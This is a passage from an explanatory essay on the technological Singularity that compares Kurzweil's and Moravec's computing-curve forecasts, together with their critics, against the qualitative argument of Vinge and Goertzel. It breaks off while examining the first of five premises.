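# The qualitative argument for the Singularity, and why its advocates separated it from exponential computing curves

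## What the Singularity means, and the two cases made for it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, above all greater-than-human intelligence, changes life so much that earlier models of the future stop working. Mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have debated the idea since the mid-twentieth century. They disagree about what would cause it, how quickly it would unfold and when. Some advocates argue from charts of computer power, which has multiplied at a fairly steady rate for decades. Others argue from what certain technologies would do once they existed, and use the charts mainly to guess at a date.

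### The technologies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and solve problems across the range of subjects that people can. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not an AGI because it could do little besides play chess. Researchers have never agreed on an exact threshold for AGI. Superintelligence means a mind far beyond the best human minds, and much of the writing on the Singularity treats AGI as the step before it.

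Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines would place molecules or atoms precisely. The American engineer Eric Drexler developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s. Its keen readers included the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists around the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, lists their hopes: computers millions of times denser and faster than those of the day, robots small enough to repair a cell from inside, and desktop factories that could copy themselves in hours.

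Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence through biology, brain-computer interfaces or close work with computers. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought a mild form already existed. He wrote that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, first described the trend in 1965. Writers on the Singularity often extend the term to the amount of computation that a given sum of money buys, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil does in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002).

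### Exponential growth and growth to infinity

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its present size, so that every doubling takes the same time. Computing is one example, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, thought scientific knowledge was another, doubling every 10 to 20 years. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 65,536-fold in 32 years, after 16 doublings, but it is still finite then and at every later date. An exponential curve also has no special point. Viewed from any year, the past looks flat and the future steep, so anyone who wants a date from such a curve has to bring in a threshold from somewhere else, such as the computing power of a human brain.

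Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 16 years, then 8, then 4, then 2, and so on. These intervals add up to 32 years, so the quantity would double infinitely many times and become infinite at the end of that time. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses an equation that covers both cases. If $X$ is the stock of knowledge, then

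$$X'(t) = gX(t)^{\varphi}$$

where $g$ sets the pace and the exponent $\varphi$ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps in producing more. When $\varphi$ equals 1, growth is exponential. When $\varphi$ is even slightly above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, and below 1 it grows more slowly than an exponential. Economists, Sandberg notes, tend to choose their equations so as to rule out the explosive case. He thinks this too hasty. A model with an infinity in it may fit real growth well for a time and then fail near the fatal date, when something that the model leaves out gets in the way.

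Few if any advocates of the Singularity expect infinite progress, so the objection critics sometimes raise, that nothing physical becomes infinite, applies to almost none of them. One version does not involve acceleration. Sandberg credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a sketch in which human intelligence stays at a constant level $X$ while machine intelligence rises linearly, $Y(t) = a + bt$. Machines match humans at time $(X - a)/b$ and then surpass them. People notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it, so this steady progress would look like years of stagnation followed by a sudden leap.

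### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 memorial tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge, who quotes the passage, thought that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about superhuman minds in 1965, without using the word "singularity", when he predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

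Vinge joined the word "Singularity" to the idea. He spoke about it in the 1980s and popularized it in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. His 1993 paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, the version later writers cite, defines the Singularity as the change that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. He later explained his choice of word in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005). In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity fails, with or without an infinity. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

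On the Extropians' email list, the word "singularity" soon had several meanings. Hibbert and colleagues' FAQ defines the Singularity as the time when technological progress is at its fastest, before physical limits begin to slow it, and gives Vinge's meaning as an alternative. In *Re: Black Goo*, a 1997 message to the list, Bostrom proposed keeping "singularity" for immensely accelerated change, whether or not anyone could predict the result, and calling the limit of prediction "the horizon". He worried that using "singularity" for the limit of prediction gave people an excuse to stop thinking, and reported that Drexler had recently given a similar warning.

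Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In his earlier exchange with More, he had preferred More's picture of the event as a "surge" to that of a "wall" that no one can see past. He thought a wall would imply infinite change, whereas growth in a surge stays exponential and only looks infinite to someone who cannot keep up. He expected the surge in the first half of this century. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, describes the word's use as inconsistent and says that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

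### The 1998 symposium and Bostrom's three claims

Because the term had so many meanings, discussions tended to drift. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to focus discussion on Vinge's idea alone. He invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Good, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not comment. An open debate followed on the Extropians' list from September 6 to 20. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reunited eight of the commentators in print.

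Bostrom's comment separated three claims that the single word had covered:

- **Verticality:** at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** people create artificial minds superior to their own.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point, people now can foresee almost nothing.

Any of these could hold without the others. Bostrom doubted unpredictability in particular, and *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes his counterexamples at length. He argued that a superintelligence would probably start colonizing space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, economic reasoning would predict some of their behavior. And since people would create the new minds, or become them, they might influence what those minds valued and so know something about the resulting world.

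In his replies, Vinge treated verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He also agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a Singularity, because tools and design problems would grow too complex and progress would level off. He still intuitively favored the strong claim about unpredictability, but was content to defend a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than before. He reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result if technical progress continued "for another few years", and it would bring forms of progress that people would find harder to understand than past advances.

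Even this short version includes a forecast, in the phrase "another few years", and Hanson focused on it. He argued that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman machines might appear and transform the world sometime in the next billion years. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. The timing was the radical part of the view, and Hanson found analogies but no real analysis to support it in Vinge's replies.

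### Yudkowsky's three schools

Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the field again, this time by people's arguments, into three schools. Each has a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim."

He placed Kurzweil in the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

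Vinge represents the event horizon view, named after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because we would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it would do. For example, anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess at its level. Yampolskiy turns this argument into a short proof by contradiction, but the proof covers only a mind's specific decisions. The chess example does not show that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because Deep Blue's developers could foresee that it would try to win even though they could not foresee its moves.

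The third school, the intelligence explosion, goes back to Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself in it. Its core claim is that technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with better brain-computer interfaces would design the next and better generation of them. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, though not necessarily along a smooth exponential curve, and that the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

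Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. If technology speeds itself up, the means of improving intelligence should come sooner, and better minds would then speed up technology and make the future stranger. But extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such a description. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would outpace the old curve. If either of those two claims is right, a smooth computing curve can at most help to date the arrival of such AI, and is no guide to what comes afterward.

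In 2009, Sandberg counted nine meanings of "Singularity" but found that the main ones fell into three groups similar to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence.

### The two arguments

Advocates have used these claims to make two different cases, and the same person has often made both. Vinge's account of what superhuman minds would do does not depend on a particular rate of progress, but he based his dates on the trend in hardware. Bostrom separated speed from superintelligence in his comment on Vinge. In the same year, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), he compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the progress of hardware and put the arrival of superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. The names used below for the two cases are labels of convenience,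 as advocates state their positions in many different ways.

The qualitative argument for the Singularity is based on what certain technologies would do once they exist, regardless of how fast they arrive. Its advocates argue that human-level machine intelligence, molecular-scale manufacturing and the re-engineering of human biology are all possible, and that people have strong reasons to pursue them. They conclude that success will bring a radical break in history, especially once intelligence rises past the human level.

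The curve argument for the Singularity, and for its date, rests on extending measured exponential trends, chiefly in computing. The amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled at a fairly steady rate for decades. If that continues, affordable machines will match the raw computing power of the human brain in a year that anyone can calculate. Machine intelligence should reach the human level, and then surpass it, around then or soon after.

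## The argument from computing curves

Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the curve argument its fullest form. Both supplied figures for the price of computation and the computing power of the brain. Kurzweil also offered a theory of why the price keeps falling, proposed brain scanning as a source of software, and extended the calculation to a date for the Singularity.

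### A century of cheaper computation

Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, which engineers have made since about 1958, and a trend that depends on one technology can end with it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, therefore plotted how much computing power $1,000 bought for each of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. By 1940 mechanical calculators had made arithmetic a thousand times faster than by hand. From 1940 to 1980 the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold. Capacity doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year by the late 1990s.

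Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, found the same bend in a chart of 49 machines. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend had continued through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits, so Moore's law, which covers only integrated circuits, was its fifth stage.

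This record is a good reason to distrust announcements that the trend is about to stop. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometers across, experienced engineers published many articles arguing that they could not shrink much further. The engineers cited heat, stray impurities and interference between wires. Chip makers solved these problems, and progress sped up. Similar articles appeared in 1996. Kurzweil himself expected flat circuits to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them.

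### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil also offered a mechanism, which he called the law of accelerating returns. People use the technology they have to develop better technology, as when engineers design new computers on existing ones. A technology that gets cheaper also attracts more investment, which further speeds up its development. He thinks biological evolution works the same way, with each stage building on the methods of the one before.

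His model has two main quantities: $V$, the computing power a dollar buys, and $W$, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that $V$ is proportional to $W$ and that $W$ grows in proportion to $V$. Together these assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, the case $\varphi = 1$ in the equation Sandberg discusses. Kurzweil then lets spending on computation, $N$, grow exponentially as well:

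$$W'(t) = k\,N(t)\,W(t), \qquad N(t) = N_0 e^{at}$$

The growth rate of knowledge is now $kN(t)$, which itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. It grows faster than any ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil makes an algebra error here, and the formula he prints has $t^2$ in the exponent, so it grows more slowly than his assumptions imply. However, the curve he fits to the twentieth-century data is a double exponential.

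He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Counting each decade at its final rate gives roughly that total, while smooth growth at the same pace gives about 14,800 years. Technical progress has no agreed unit, so this part of the law is much harder to check than the price of computation.

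Kurzweil's argument also drew on technologies other than computers. He wrote in 2001 that the Singularity would result from many technologies acting on one another. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) has a long section each on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and by "robotics" he mainly meant human-level AI. He expected exponential progress to drive all three.

### The brain's computing power and the date of 2029

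Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue whose function is fairly well understood. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes $10^9$ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives $10^{14}$. As a check, Moravec noted that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a computer running $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

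Kurzweil added other estimates in *The Singularity Is Near*. Software that locates sounds as well as people do needs about $10^{11}$ calculations per second, and the regions of the brain that handle hearing contain at least 0.1 percent of its neurons, which again suggests about $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, suggested $10^{15}$. He adopted $10^{16}$ to be safe. He thought copying a particular person's mind might take $10^{19}$, because a program would have to simulate the individual neurons. His methods agree fairly well, but they all scale up from small parts of the brain that handle sensation or movement, and assume that the rest needs a similar amount of computation for its size.

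Moravec argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he thought required a "brain" costing about $1,000. He expected that price in the 2020s. Kurzweil's chart showed that $1,000 would buy $10^{16}$ calculations per second in 2025, but he moved the date to about 2020 because he assumed that specialized chips and idle computers on the Internet would provide more computation for the same money.

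The software would take about a decade longer. Kurzweil expected most of it to come from studying the brain, since by his count the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) argues that the brain's design must be far simpler than the brain itself, because the whole genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. Kurzweil presented the study of the brain as something like an existence proof that the software was attainable, and did not claim it was the only route.

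Kurzweil therefore expected researchers to have working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He also expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the decade. In this test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass by 2029, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

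### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil's Singularity requires more than a machine that matches one person, so he compares the computing power that people manufacture in a year with the power of all human brains combined. Ten billion brains at $10^{16}$ calculations per second each come to $10^{26}$. He assumes the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computation, or a billion times $1,000.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
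|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| New computing power made each year | $10^{26}$ | $10^{35}$ |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil set the date of the Singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times greater than human intelligence. He thought an advantage that large would change human life enough to deserve the name, but that parity would not.

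If a brain really needs $10^{19}$ calculations per second, a thousand times Kurzweil's estimate, every target rises a thousandfold, and reaching it takes about ten more doublings, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Kurzweil put the delay at about eight years, which moves the Singularity to 2053. An underestimate by a factor of a million would delay it by about 15 years, and one by a factor of a billion by about 21. Each further factor of a thousand adds less delay than the last because he expects the doublings to keep coming faster. If they came at a constant rate instead, a thousandfold error would move the date to 2055 with one doubling a year, or to 2065 with one every two years.

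Errors of that size are quite possible. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1970s he put the brain at about $10^{12}$ operations per second, a hundredth of his 1998 figure. He argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that electronics could close the millionfold gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems within ten years. Dettmers (2015), who works on deep learning, thought Kurzweil's figure far too low. He pointed to evidence that the connections between neurons process information as well as pass it along, which would raise the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

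The pace of doubling matters even more. Getting from $10^{17}$ to $10^{26}$ takes about 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows roughly 13 years for them, or about five months each. Yet in a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year, which he calculated as a billionfold gain in 30 years. At that steady pace, his threshold would fall in the early 2060s, and at one doubling every two years, in the early 2090s. The 2045 date therefore depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink, as it did on the charts of the twentieth century.

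### Choosing and fitting the trends

Several readers thought Kurzweil found exponential curves because he was looking for them. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* accuses him of cherry-picking, since many technologies have not followed his law. One of the trends he charted, the clock speed of microprocessors, stopped growing exponentially around the time his book came out, mainly because of heat. Desktop chips reached 3 to 4 billion cycles per second by about 2005, and two decades later the fastest ran at only around 6 billion. Kurzweil had noticed that Intel was starting to put several processors on one chip, which did keep total computing power growing, but a date predicted from clock speed alone would have been badly wrong.

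Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) gave another example, from Kurzweil's own field. It granted that information technologies were accelerating but noted that speech recognition had shown diminishing returns in accuracy. The slowdown ended when neural networks cut error rates sharply in the following decade, but the example still shows that progress can stay slow for years in a technology that runs on ever cheaper chips.

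Kurzweil defends his forecasts by arguing that overall progress is predictable even though individual projects are not, just as physicists can predict the behavior of a gas without following any one molecule. The comparison works best for the price of computation, where many companies compete to improve one measurable quantity. It works less well for technology as a whole, because the forecaster decides what to count.

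In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2006) criticized Kurzweil for presenting a correlation coefficient, $R^2$, as evidence that his curves fit the data. The coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, so it can equal 1 even when the curve lies far from the data. Modis preferred measures based on the distance between each data point and the curve. He later found that, by one such measure, an S-curve fitted the growth of the US economy about three times better than Kurzweil's exponential.

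Modis's complaint about Kurzweil's charts of cosmic and human history was more damaging. Those charts combine 15 lists of milestones, from the formation of the galaxy to the Internet, to show that major events arrive ever faster. Modis had compiled most of the data himself. One list consisted of his own guesses, he had added the dates to another, and the fifteenth was Kurzweil's average of 13 of the others. Lists that share so much material are weak evidence for Kurzweil's claim that the acceleration did not depend on any one selection of events.

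The way he plots the milestones also helps to produce the line. The chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. That gap can't be longer than the time since the event, so recent events must have short gaps. Almost any list that covers recent events in more detail than ancient ones would show some of this apparent acceleration.

### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

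Modis's broader objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Growth usually follows a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched letter S:

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-\alpha(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $M$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ the midpoint and $\alpha$ the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Growth slows as the curve nears the ceiling, just as a rabbit population grows more slowly when it runs out of grass.

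Kurzweil agreed that each computing technology follows an S-curve, but he replied that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential. He also accepted an ultimate limit, but put it very high. He estimated that a one-kilogram computer could perform about $10^{42}$ calculations per second without getting very hot, and that the laws of physics would allow about $10^{50}$.

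Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, answered that growth slows between one S-curve and the next. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, added that a chain of small S-curves sits inside a larger one, which also levels off. The slow periods are a serious problem for the date, because thirty doublings in 13 years leave no room for even a short one. They are less of a problem for the idea that computers will eventually become powerful enough, since a pause only delays that.

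Modis had less success in estimating where the ceiling lay. He examined how close past cases of growth, such as American oil production, had been to their ceilings when they began to look explosive. In 2012 he concluded that at most a further 14-fold increase usually remained. But he had shown that an exponential has no objective point at which it becomes explosive, so his results depended on where he chose to put that point. For Moore's law, one of his cases, he also had to assume the ceiling. He expected transistor counts to rise by less than a factor of eight. The largest microprocessors of 2012 had about 3 billion transistors, which implies a limit of around 25 billion. By 2020 an Nvidia graphics chip had 54 billion.

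He was also skeptical of Kurzweil's double exponential, which appears only when speed is divided by price. The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano objected that human population had, because its growth rate rose over the ages from about 0.001 percent a year to about 1 percent. He added that such growth could not continue indefinitely.

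### Chips and prices in the mid-2020s

Moore's law in its original sense had slowed surprisingly little by the middle of the 2020s. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, joins two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. Counting only one piece, the number of transistors doubled about every 25 months for more than half a century. However, part of the gain came from making chips much larger, and larger chips cost more.

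Computing power per dollar has kept up less well with Kurzweil's curve. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about $10^{14}$ operations per second at standard precision. That is about $5 \times 10^{13}$ for $1,000, excluding the rest of the computer, or about 1/200 of the $10^{16}$ he projected for 2025. AI programs can often use much less precise arithmetic. At the card's lowest precision, $1,000 buys about $8 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, which is still only about 1/12 of his projection.

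In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that a personal computer performed a little over $10^9$ calculations per second, so his projection needed about 23 doublings in 20 years. The graphics card's speed amounts to 16 doublings at standard precision and just under 20 at the lowest. Even that comparison overstates the growth, because graphics chips in 2005 were already much faster than the processors he had in mind. Computation became far cheaper, but the doublings did not keep speeding up as the 2045 date requires.

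### No special place on an exponential

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that even if every chart were accurate, the Singularity would always seem near and never come, because an exponential looks equally steep from every year. He cited the blogger Kevin Drum, who had extended Kurzweil's chart of milestones to the present and found that it showed the Singularity happening right then. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded the same about his own time. Kelly reposted the essay 20 years later because people still believed they were living through a singularity, a belief he regards as a permanent illusion.

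Kurzweil replied in 2006 that Drum's extension was invalid. The chart used a logarithmic scale for time, counted backward from the present, so its line can't be extended into the future. He meant it only to show that change had accelerated. A forecast needs ordinary calendar time on one axis and a measured quantity, such as computing power per dollar, on the other. He agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects change as it grows. When the network that became the Internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but it changed the world when it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, which was also three doublings.

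The reply is good as far as it goes, since water warming at a steady rate still boils at a particular temperature. But making it means conceding that the shape of the curve cannot identify the Singularity, which undercuts Kurzweil's own talk of a "knee" at which growth turns explosive. He is left with his threshold, and in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the calculation, AI Impacts found no argument for setting it at a factor of a billion. Machines that equaled all of humanity's brains in the early 2030s might well transform the world already. The factor makes more sense as an upper bound, by which something drastic should have happened, than as an estimate of when it will.

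### From hardware to intelligence

The calculation so far concerns only hardware, and a computer with a brain's processing power may be no more intelligent than a pocket calculator. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, disputes the labels that match points on Kurzweil's computing curve to the brains of various animals, but not the curve itself. Defenders tend to reply that moving a label changes the date by only a year or two. That answers doubts about the size of the estimate, but not about whether a given number of calculations per second amounts to a mind at all.

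Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and counted on brain scanning for the rest. The biologist P. Z. Myers replied in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that nobody can buy a copy of the brain's operating system and install it. Researchers would have to work out how it runs, and knowing how the processor works would not be enough. AI Impacts found that Kurzweil showed exponential improvement in scanners and databases, but did not measure how quickly understanding followed or compare that pace with the pace of hardware. Doubling the detail of a scan does not double what researchers understand about the brain. In 2024, when his schedule called for models of nearly the whole human brain, the largest complete wiring diagram of an adult brain was a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons.

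Moravec also argued that AI had improved about as fast as researchers got better computers. At a million instructions per second, programs could follow a white line, and at 100 million they could follow a road. On slow machines the best programs were carefully handcrafted, but on faster ones, programs that learned from examples overtook them. By 1998 this had happened in both handwriting and speech recognition. If the pattern held, nobody would need to understand the brain in detail, because enough computing power would let machines find much of the software for themselves.

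Hanson asked which computers progress in AI depended on, in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). If it depended on the typical researcher's computer, funders could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. If it depended on the most powerful computer available to any researcher, the typical computer hardly mattered. Moravec had assumed that nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available more cheaply, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 hardware.

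The large language models of the 2020s came much closer to Moravec's route than to brain scanning, since companies made them by training neural networks on huge amounts of text. But because millions of people could use a single model, the companies spent many millions of dollars training one instead of waiting for cheap machines. The size of the budget therefore mattered as well as the price of computation, and charts of computing power per $1,000 show only the price.

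## The argument from what the technologies would do, premise by premise

Some participants in the 1990s debates, including the AI theorist Alexander Chislenko, distrusted arguments from trends altogether. Commenting on Vinge's idea for Hanson's 1998 discussion, Chislenko recalled that people had first watched population, which for a while seemed to be growing toward infinity. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy use, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for whatever was then growing fastest. He and his son had once calculated when the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko wrote that projecting a trend without analyzing its mechanism is "just a mental exercise," and that a qualitative understanding of the process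 matters much more.

He also doubted that better hardware would be enough. If programmers can model the mind of a small insect today, a million times more memory and speed will only give them "a lot of very fast insects." Building a more capable mind would take better design methods.

In his reply, Vinge agreed that people pay most attention to the trend of the moment, but he thought hardware trends deserved special attention because of the plausible connection between powerful computation and superhuman intelligence. On this view, a chart of computing power matters only if there is a separate reason to think that computing power leads to new kinds of minds, and the qualitative argument consists of such reasons. Chislenko did not advocate that argument. He did not expect dramatic change at any single point, and thought progress might run into natural limits.

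### Goertzel's Transcension

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel put the argument in a form that does not depend on speed. His two main assumptions were that science and technology would continue their broad and rapid advance, and that enough progress would make several radical technologies possible. He listed AGI, molecular nanotechnology, life-extending drugs, and the genetic engineering of wildly novel organisms. He thought both assumptions highly likely but not certain, because unknown physical limits might rule the technologies out, or people might first reduce themselves to Stone Age conditions.

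Goertzel used "Singularity" to mean an advance of technology so fast that people cannot keep up with it, which brings about a fundamental change in life and mind. He used "Transcension" for the same change at any speed. He wrote that a Transcension could happen without exponential growth, and eventually even with "a linear or logarithmic advance in technology." He borrowed the word "Transcension" from a novel by Damien Broderick and from the futurist John Smart. Others had already looked for a name with fewer mathematical connotations. When Peter McCluskey suggested "the transcendence" in 1998, Vinge liked it because it did not imply that anything becomes infinite.

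Goertzel regarded the technologies mainly as "enablers." He cared about a change in the "order of being," meaning the way minds experience the world and the way people live together. He compared it with the emergence of language, civilization and rational thought, which produced human experience out of the experience of earlier animals. He saw no good reason to think the modern human mind was the last stage. The comparison helps explain why he treated speed as secondary, since language transformed our ancestors' lives whether it took a thousand years to develop or a hundred thousand.

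He did not reject acceleration, though. His first assumption includes rapid progress, which is more than the argument needs, and he thought a Singularity "extremely likely." He also admitted that speed matters a lot in practice, since nobody has to worry now about a Transcension 10,000 years away. *Singularity Objections*, a 2008 list of objections and replies, goes further, describing the Singularity as a worthwhile goal even if reaching it takes thousands of years. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) said that predicting what will happen is generally much easier than predicting when.

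### Superhuman intelligence as the cause

Cheap manufacturing and longer lives might make people richer and healthier without changing what they are, so the technologies on Goertzel's list may not all bring a Transcension. Vinge's 1993 account was narrower. He attributed the coming change specifically to the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity."

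Vinge based this on an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt to new problems at the speed of natural selection, which tests each solution by whether the animals survive. People can imagine a course of action and reject it if it looks bad, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to imagine and test actions even faster would create a world as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

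Vinge expected progress to level off if superhuman minds never appeared. The result might resemble the golden age that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. Stent had named transhuman intelligence as one development that would overturn his forecast. Vinge argued that even life extension eventually raised the question of intelligence, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. Anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would therefore have to become something greater.

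Vinge described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network and its users "wake up" together as a superhuman mind.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

He thought intelligence amplification would probably be much easier than pure AI, because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems.

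Goertzel lists more technologies but reaches much the same conclusion. He expected AGI to be the main driver of the Transcension because it would make the other inventions. If molecular nanotechnology came first, people would use it to build extremely powerful hardware for AGI. If biology came first, a detailed understanding of the brain would let people imitate human intelligence in software and then improve on it. He suspected that either technology would lead to AGI before it could bring about a Singularity on its own. Yudkowsky likewise described AI as one of several technologies that might break the upper limit on intelligence that has held for tens of thousands of years. He added that his kind of Singularity "has little to do with Moore's Law."

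### The premises

Taken together, these accounts rest on five premises:

1. Science and technology will continue to advance.
2. AGI, molecular nanotechnology and the re-engineering of human biology are possible, and enough progress will bring them within reach.
3. People will build them once they can.
4. At least one of them will lead to greater-than-human intelligence.
5. Greater-than-human intelligence will change life so much that earlier models of the future stop working.

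If all five premises are true, a Transcension will happen eventually. To argue for a Singularity, advocates must add that the change will be quick once it begins, which most infer from the claim that intelligence can improve itself.

None of the premises includes a rate of progress. But the argument works only if all five are true, so small doubts add up. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 59 percent.

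### Premise 1: progress continues

Many paths count as continued progress. Suppose some measure of technological capability stands at 100 today, and the radical technologies become possible at 1,000. The table compares four paths, with $t$ in years.

| Path | After 10 years | After 30 years | Reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 7 percent a year | 197 | 761 | after 34 years |
| Adds 1 a year | 110 | 130 | after 900 years |
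| $100 + 100\ln(1+t)$ | 340 | 443 | after about 8,100 years |
| $900 - 800e^{-0.1t}$ | 606 | 860 | never |

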